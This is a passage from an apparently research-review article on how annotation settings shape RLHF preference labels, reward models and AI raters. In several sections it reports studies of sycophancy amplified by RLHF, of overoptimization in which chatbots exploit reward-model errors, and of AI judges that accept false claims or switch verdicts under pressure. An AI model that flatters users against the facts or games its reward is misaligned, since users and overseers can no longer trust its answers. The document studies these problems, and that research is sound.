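Wu then tested whether corrupted reward models would choose worse responses. The test used best-of-N, which generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model choose among up to 64 of them, and scored the chosen responses with a reward model trained on the clean labels.

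The clean reward model improved this score by 0.335 over a random choice. The gain shrank as corruption increased and disappeared when Wu had swapped half of the labels, because at that rate the labels contain no information about which response people preferred. But the scores that the corrupted models assigned kept rising as N increased, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving.

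The clean reward model is an imperfect standard because it was trained on the original labels, which may contain setting effects. Wu also selected among existing responses rather than training a chatbot with the corrupted reward models.

Random swaps are only a stand-in for the effects of annotation setting. They push every preference towards 50% and favour no particular kind of response, so the experiment provides evidence about tedious screens and careless clicking, but much less about a time limit that makes annotators favour longer responses. Even Wu's selective swaps depended on how close the two responses in a pair were, not on what they contained.

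### Small advantages after optimisation

Training a chatbot against a reward model can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of producing one response instead of another by:

exp(β × difference in their scores)

The number β measures how strongly training optimizes the reward. It is larger when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weaker.

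Suppose the original model gives the long and the short answer equally often. A reward model trained on unhurried labels scores the short answer 0.3 higher, and one trained on rushed labels scores the long answer 0.3 higher. After training, the chatbot would produce the long answer this often:

| Strength of optimisation, β | Reward from unhurried labels | Reward from rushed labels |
|---|---|---|
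| 1 | 43% | 57% |
| 5 | 18% | 82% |
| 10 | 5% | 95% |

The two groups of annotators differed by about 15 percentage points, but the two chatbots differ by 90 points at the strongest setting. The same process also amplifies genuine preferences, so a large change in behaviour does not show that the labels were wrong. But an effect of the annotation setting that is too small to worry a pollster could be obvious to a chatbot's users.

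In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this process for responses that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the original model's responses, it is positively correlated with exp(β × reward). When β is small, sycophancy increases if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

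The effect also depends on how often the original model produces the behaviour. In the length example, rushed labels and a β of 5 raise the share of long answers from 50% to 82%. If the original model gave the long answer only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to about 4%.

Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average reward to the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing responses get a higher average reward than correcting responses when the average log-odds of preferring them are positive. Agreeing responses can therefore be the majority choice in most pairs and still get the lower average reward. If annotators choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 5% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.11, so the correcting responses get the higher average reward.

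With strong optimisation, a few agreeing responses with exceptionally high scores can make sycophancy more common, even if agreeing responses score poorly on average. A developer who checks only a reward model's average scores could therefore miss the problem.

### Testing the direction of amplification

Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure. In another, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models.

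On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the reward model gave agreeing responses the higher average score. The researchers then used best-of-N, selecting the highest-scoring of N responses from an ordinary chat model. Increasing N made sycophantic answers more common on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and rarer where it scored correction higher.

This is good evidence that optimisation follows the direction of the reward. The experiment did not examine the labels behind the reward models, so it cannot show whether a setting, the annotators' own beliefs or something else made them favour agreement. There is similar uncertainty about the GPT-4o update, in which thumbs-up data probably contributed to sycophancy.

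Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who label responses to their own prompts may favour answers that repeat their own mistakes, which independent annotators are less likely to share. The researchers therefore expect feedback from prompt writers to produce more sycophancy, but they have not tested this.

### Too much optimisation

A chatbot can also exploit errors in a reward model that no annotator would endorse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used one large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones on its choices. As they optimised harder against a small reward model, the large model's score for the outputs first rose and then fell.

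For best-of-N, they summarised the pattern with this formula:

true gain = d × (a − b × d)

The distance d measures how far selection moves the responses from those of the original model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the true gain would peak at a distance of 2.5, reached by choosing the best of about 1,400 responses, and choosing from more would reduce the gain.

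Gao and colleagues found that more training data improved the true score and reduced the later decline. Their labels always matched the true standard, so more data brought the small reward model closer to it. More data would not correct a setting effect shared by all the labels. If every label came from rushed annotators, for example, more data would bring the reward model closer to the preferences of rushed annotators.

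In later work, Aouad and colleagues conclude that a developer with more comparisons can safely let training move further from the original model. This makes sense when label errors are independent. But when the labels share a shift, adding more of them does not remove it, and a developer who followed this advice with a larger dataset would amplify the shift more.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to different annotation settings, trained a current language model on each set of labels, and compared how the resulting models behave. Several studies have done part of this.

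Among studies with human annotators, the grid-game experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest to showing how shifted labels change the reward model. They randomly assigned changes in the annotation setup and traced the effects to the learned reward function and the play it produced. But the experiments did not involve a language model, and most of the groups were very small.

One of their results shows why it is worth measuring behaviour as well as labels. Training people to judge by regret had no detectable effect on their choices in a new game, but reward functions learned from those choices led to near-optimal play more often than ones learned from untrained people's choices. The difference could be due to chance in such a small sample, or the learning method may have been sensitive to differences that the comparison of labels missed.

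Wang and colleagues trained much larger reward models, with 70 billion parameters, on either scores or graded choices for the same collection of responses. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, the best model trained on scores got 93.0% and the best trained directly on choices got 92.7%. A model trained first on the scores and then on the choices got 93.7%, which suggests that each format contained information the other lacked.

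These results suggest that the format makes little difference to overall accuracy, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of format. The annotators' scores could have influenced their choices, and the researchers used a different training method for each kind of label. Two reward models can also be equally accurate on a benchmark but differ in how much they favour length or caution. Wang and colleagues then trained chat models, but for their main results they used a reward model that combined both formats.

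*AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, varied the AI model that supplied the labels and the scoring method, then trained a chatbot from the same 8-billion-parameter language model on 30,000 pairs each time. Because the annotators were AI models, the study does not show how the annotation setting affects people. Kern and colleagues randomised the screen layout for human annotators, but they trained older models to classify tweets rather than chatbots.

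It is unknown how much of the annotation setting's effect on human labels carries over to a modern chatbot. Developers mix labels from several sources and combine human preferences with other training signals, which could dilute the effect, but optimisation could make it larger. An experiment to measure the outcome would need at least two separate groups of annotators under each setting, because chatbots trained on labels from different people will differ somewhat even when the setting is the same. Only a larger difference between settings would show that the setting mattered.

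## Testing, correcting and documenting the annotation setting

A developer can measure how the annotation setting affects labels while collecting them for training. This requires some random assignment, some repeated labeling and better records than most projects keep, but nearly all of the labels can still be used for training.

### An annotation project with a built-in experiment

Eckman and colleagues describe how survey researchers spend weeks or months revising questions until most people understand them in the same way, then try the questionnaire on a small group before using it. An annotation project could start the same way. A pretest will reveal confusing instructions, but not how a layout influences people's choices, because people are often unaware of that influence. Measuring it requires comparing annotations from different settings.

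Suppose a developer can afford 20,000 labels, with 200 annotators each judging 100 pairs of responses. The developer is considering one screen where annotators only choose the better response and another where they mark factual errors before choosing. It randomly assigns annotators to teams, then randomly gives half of each team one screen and half the other.

Each annotator makes 100 judgments. Seventy-five are on pairs that nobody else sees, 20 are on pairs from a shared set of 400, and 5 are on pairs that the same person judged at least a week earlier. Each pair in the shared set gets five labels under each screen.

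| Element | What it measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to two screens | The screen's effect on choices, for example of longer answers | A second screen to build and support |
| Each response appears first equally often | The effect of position | Almost none |
| Shared pairs | Disagreement between annotators, and how the screen's effect varies between kinds of pair | 3,600 fewer distinct pairs |
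| Repeated pairs | How often people contradict themselves | 1,000 fewer distinct pairs |
| Random allocation of pairs to annotators | Differences in taste between annotators | Experts cannot specialise |
| Random allocation of annotators to teams | Differences between team leads | Less convenient staffing |

The developer gets 15,400 distinct pairs instead of 20,000. Each screen has 10,000 labels, but if labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, those 10,000 give only as much information as about 920 independent labels. The standard error of the difference between screens is then about 2.3 percentage points. Hiring 400 people for 50 judgments each would reduce it to 1.7 points with the same number of labels.

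Using both screens in every team keeps a lead's preferences from being confused with the effect of the screen, but colleagues with different screens may discuss their work. The developer could instead have everyone switch screens halfway through. This would remove differences between people from the comparison, but habits from the first screen might carry over to the second.

With the shared pairs, the developer can check whether two people with the same screen agree more often than two people with different screens. The experiment by Kern and colleagues lacked this comparison.

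The software should also record the time spent on each screen and the device used. Survey researchers call such records paradata, and collecting them raises privacy questions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using timestamps and the share of recent prompts that were distressing as rough measures of strain. They also suggest checking whether labels change suddenly when the guidelines or the vendor's policies change. Researchers can use these checks to decide what to test next, though the checks cannot prove what caused a change.

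Repeated and shared items also let a developer divide the variation in labels by source. Chew and colleagues did this with four annotators, who labelled whether one sentence followed from another in 500 items and explained their labels. Two months later, the annotators judged the labels and explanations again. When the researchers counted every departure from the consensus as an error, errors varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 in log-odds). When they counted only the labels that annotators later rejected themselves, errors varied far more between annotators than between items (1.19 and 0.05). Four people are too few for precise estimates, but the reversal shows how much the results depend on what counts as an error.

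### How many annotators an item needs

Averaging several people's ratings of the same response reduces noise. Let r be the reliability of one rating, meaning the share of its variation that comes from differences between responses. If k people rate each response and their errors are independent, averaging divides the noise variance by k. The reliability of the average is then given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

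R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In Broukhim and colleagues' study, r was 0.24 for people who read chatbot responses and 0.31 for people who listened to them.

| Raters per response | Reliability if r = 0.24 | Reliability if r = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Each additional rater helps less than the one before. Readers would need 29 raters per response to reach 0.90.

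Training data seldom needs that many raters per item. A reward model combines information from many pairs, so it will usually learn more from 9,000 pairs with one label each than from 1,000 pairs with nine labels each. Extra raters are more useful for a test set, where label errors can make a good model look worse than it is.

### Why agreement does not show validity

High reliability means that another group of people working in the same setting would give similar average ratings. The ratings could still measure quality poorly, and if the setting affects all raters in the same way, it can even make their ratings more reliable.

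Suppose differences in quality contribute 0.24 to the variance of ratings and noise contributes 0.76, so one rating has a reliability of 0.24. The developer then introduces a time limit that makes all annotators give longer responses higher ratings. Length is unrelated to quality, and this preference for it adds 0.20 to the variance between responses.

| Measure | No time limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
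| Reliability of one rating | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Reliability of the average of nine | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between the average of nine and quality | 0.86 | 0.68 |

A developer who chose the setting with better agreement would choose the time limit, even though ratings made under it are a worse guide to quality. Adding raters would not solve this, because as their number grew, the ratings' correlation with quality would approach 1 without the time limit but only 0.74 with it.

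*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), treats reliability, sensitivity, performance and validity as separate criteria. Reiter and colleagues summarise reliability as consistency under identical conditions, sensitivity as stability across reasonable designs, performance as agreement with a benchmark, and validity as whether the method measures the intended concept. In the built-in experiment, repeated pairs test reliability and the two screens test sensitivity. Testing validity requires outside evidence, such as whether annotators notice factual errors planted by the developer.

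### What a statistical correction can identify

A developer who finds that the annotation setting affected the labels may want to correct them instead of buying new ones. One approach is to add terms for known influences to the Bradley–Terry formula. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes two earlier models of this type: FactorBT (2019), which accounts for influences such as position, and BARP (2024), which accounts for evaluators' biases.

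Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a limit on such corrections. Their model is:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(q(A) − q(B) + c × (x(A) − x(B)) + κ)

Here q is a response's quality, x is a feature such as how elaborate it is, c is the extra weight that judges give the feature, and κ is the advantage of appearing first. We can estimate κ by showing judges each pair in both orders, but we can't estimate c from ordinary comparisons, however many we collect.

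Suppose response A is elaborate (x = 1), response B is plain (x = 0), and people's choices imply an advantage of 0.8 for A. A could be better by 0.8, with no bias towards elaborate answers, or better by only 0.3, with a bias of 0.5. If the second explanation also lowers the quality score of every other elaborate response by 0.5, both explanations predict the same choices on every pair. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with AI judges, where 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the size of the bias, c. The same algebra applies to human annotators.

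Software can still estimate c, but only with an added assumption, typically that quality is unrelated to the feature. The researchers show that correcting for a feature can help or hurt. In one part of LLMBar, a test set in which the worse answer often looks more attractive, a correction for length and format, fitted using human labels, raised an AI judge's agreement with human labels from 58% to 86%. On SummEval, a set of summaries in which people tended to rate longer ones higher, correcting for length made the judge worse at finding the best summaries.

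Randomly assigning annotators to two settings shows how much the setting changes their preferences. In the earlier example, unhurried annotators preferred the short answer by 0.3 in log-odds and rushed annotators preferred the long one by 0.3, so rushing adds 0.6 to the long answer's advantage. But the labels do not show whether to subtract 0.6 from the rushed preferences or add it to the unhurried ones.

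Xu and colleagues made c measurable by giving judges plain and elaborate versions of the same content, so any preference between the two must come from the elaboration. In their test, the added text sounded authoritative but had no content, so the judges had no good reason to prefer it. In a real chatbot answer, an extra example might help the reader, so someone would have to decide how much of the preference for it to remove.

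To calibrate labels, a developer explicitly chooses one setting as the reference. A developer with many quick labels from phones might choose careful judgments at a computer. The developer then collects both kinds of label for a sample of pairs, estimates the difference, and corrects the remaining quick labels for it. If using a phone adds 0.6 to the log-odds that the longer answer wins, a longer answer that wins 62% of quick choices would win about 47% after calibration.

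This correction works only if the sample resembles the remaining pairs and the effect is predictable. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, listening hardly changed preferences on average, but its effect varied widely from prompt to prompt, so subtracting the average effect would correct almost nothing.

Correcting for individual annotators does not solve the problem either. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a dataset on mental healthcare, fits an offset and a slope for each annotator to allow for different uses of the rating scale. The answer preferred by the question's author sometimes came last without this correction, but always ranked in the top three of five with it. However, the correction adjusts only for differences between annotators, so it would not remove a bias if the screen made all of them favour the same kind of answer.

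### Deciding which setting is right

The right reference depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators have. The evidence role appears twice in the table because evidence can concern either a fact or a community's views.

| Role of annotators | Coyne's example | When a shift in labels is an error |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Whether the model should sound excited or neutral | It moves labels away from what the designers would choose |
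| Give evidence about a fact | Whether a medication dose is correct | It makes labels less accurate |
| Give evidence about a community's views | Whether quoting offensive song lyrics is offensive | It makes the spread of labels less like the community's opinions |
| Exercise authority | Whether to take a position on a political controversy | It comes from an influence that representatives should be free of |

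The last column applies Coyne's roles to setting effects. Under these roles, the same change can be an improvement in one task and an error in another. For example, regular feedback from a team lead helps annotators learn a company's preferred tone, but if those annotators are supposed to decide a political question for the public, the same feedback undermines the reason for asking them.

The roles also affect how to check and combine labels. Agreement between annotators can be informative when a question has a factual answer, but annotators who represent a divided public should disagree. When the labels are meant to capture a community's views, Coyne recommends keeping the share of people who chose each answer, because a majority label hides the minority's views.

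Annotators can learn which role they have from how a question is worded. "Which best fits company policy?" asks them to apply the designers' views, while a question about what most people would find offensive asks them for evidence of what other people think. OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions asked for helpful, truthful and harmless outputs, and Coyne criticises them for leaving open whose standard to use. Some annotators may have followed company policy and others their own views, which could explain part of their disagreement.

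Coyne therefore recommends separate annotation pipelines for different qualities. That would cost more than asking once which response is better. The developer would also still have to weigh the results against each other, and Coyne leaves open how to do this. The developer also has to choose the role, and may prefer one that keeps the developer in control.

### Steering annotators on purpose

Every screen and instruction influences annotators, so developers have good reason to choose that influence deliberately. Without guidance, annotators may rely on a response's length or guess what a reviewer wants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that training can bring people's choices closer to the formula used to interpret them. Deliberate guidance can also keep responsibility clear. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper states openly that the researchers were aligning the model to their own preferences,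 so nobody could blame the contractors for the policy.

The objection to steered labels is that they partly repeat the guidelines, so they are poor evidence of what people independently want. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer presents decisions as those of experts or the public while keeping much of the control. D'Alonzo and colleagues point out that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour and then filter or merge the raters' disagreements. The resulting values are hard for outsiders to examine.

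Steering annotators is easiest to defend when they are openly extending the designers' judgment. It is also reasonable to steer them towards better evidence, for instance by requiring them to look up a dose. Steering is most objectionable when a company describes the results as the public's preferences. A developer can measure the influence of its guidelines by giving a randomly chosen group of annotators the question without the guidelines. Publishing both sets of labels would let readers see how much of a reported preference came from the instructions.

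### What to document

Eckman and colleagues recommend that developers publish the following with a dataset or model:

- the labelling instructions, including examples and test questions
- the wording of the questions
- information about the annotators
- whether social scientists or subject experts took part or gave advice

In slides from a talk, Eckman (2024) adds screenshots of the instrument, the order of the items and the training materials. Eckman (2025) also recommends paying annotators adequately, writing instructions at an eighth-grade reading level, and testing both the instructions and the instrument.

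Polling already has a model for such disclosure. Since 2014, companies that join AAPOR's Transparency Initiative have agreed to publish the wording and order of questions and answers, how they recruited people, and how they weighted the results. AAPOR also has a code of ethics, which its members amended in June 2026 (AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026)). Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that pollsters in the initiative are more accurate than others. Disclosure may not be the cause, because good pollsters have less reason to avoid it.

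These lists leave out several conditions that can affect preference labels, including time limits, workload, the rules for bonuses and rejections, and who reviews the work. A useful record would include them, along with the date of each change to the guidelines and a code for each annotator and team lead. Without these codes, outsiders cannot measure how similar labels from the same person or team are.

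Current documentation falls well short of this. Eckman and colleagues praise several papers from 2020 to 2022, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and note that some included screenshots of the labelling screen. Chalkidis's audit found that newer model documents disclose much less. D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that current disclosure is not enough to judge a deployed model from the standpoint of different values. Preference datasets are not much better. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, they typically contain the prompt, the responses and the choice, often with a timestamp, but annotator codes are unreliable and information about breaks or workload is usually missing.

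Developers have some legitimate reasons to withhold information. Annotators could memorise published test questions, and detailed work records might identify individuals. Neither reason justifies withholding a screenshot of the labelling screen. Developers would reduce both problems by releasing the questions after the project and replacing names with random codes.

### AI raters as substitutes

Replacing people with AI models would remove fatigue, pay and supervision from the annotation setting. It would also make experiments easier to run. People may remember a pair they have already judged, but a developer can give a model the same pair under every design, in a new session each time, and directly observe how the setting affects each item.

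Reiter and colleagues tested seven models with 12 annotation designs and ran each design three times. The designs differed in whether the model answered the questions about offensive language and hate speech together, whether it received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

| What changed | Median agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Only the run | 0.91 |
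| The design, with the same model | 0.76 |
| AI labels compared with the human majority | 0.54 |

The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and design, but a developer who only repeated one design would have found the labels very reliable.

The AI labels also varied more between designs than human labels did between Kern and colleagues' five versions. Among designs that did not ask for confidence, the standard deviation of the hate speech rate was 5.1 percentage points for AI models and 2.7 for people. But the two experiments varied different things, so this does not prove that models are more sensitive than people to the same change.

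Results from one model did not carry over to others. Showing six tweets at a time increased hate speech labels in three models and reduced them in four. The models' stated confidence was a poor substitute for testing, because it matched how consistent their own labels were better than it matched their agreement with people. Asking the models for their confidence also changed the labels. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs on the same items, separately for each model.

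That experiment used single tweets, but Xu and colleagues tested AI judges on comparisons. They built answers from true and false statements and padded some with empty elaboration. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model, always preferred the padded answer when two answers had equal content. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the five best answers in all three sets they judged, without correction. Even these stronger judges favoured the answer shown first. For GPT-5.1, the estimated advantage was 0.95, enough for the first answer to win 72% of choices between equally good answers. Answer order therefore needs to be counterbalanced for AI raters too.

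Wu examined whether AI judges stand by their choices. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of responses and explained their choices. The next message falsely stated, in a calm tone, that the model had preferred the other response and asked why that response was stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

When the first answer contained only the choice and no explanation, four models became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that some models had been checking the statement against their own earlier text. But six models remained almost perfect without the explanation.

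Social pressure had a much stronger effect. When the message instead stated the model's choice correctly but pressed the model to change it, the median rate of switching was 91.4% among the 13 models with usable results.

An ordinary AI rater judges each pair once and nobody disputes its answer, so these rates do not measure errors in routine labelling. They matter more when a judge sees a user's complaint or discusses its verdict with another model. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

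How far AI raters can replace people also depends on the annotators' role. AI raters can apply designers' written principles, and developers can check their factual judgments against known answers. AI raters cannot have the authority of a representative sample of the public, although Coyne describes a method in which a representative group of people chooses the principles a model applies. A developer who wants to learn a community's views still needs labels from people to check the AI raters against, and the setting in which those people work can affect which AI rater appears most accurate.
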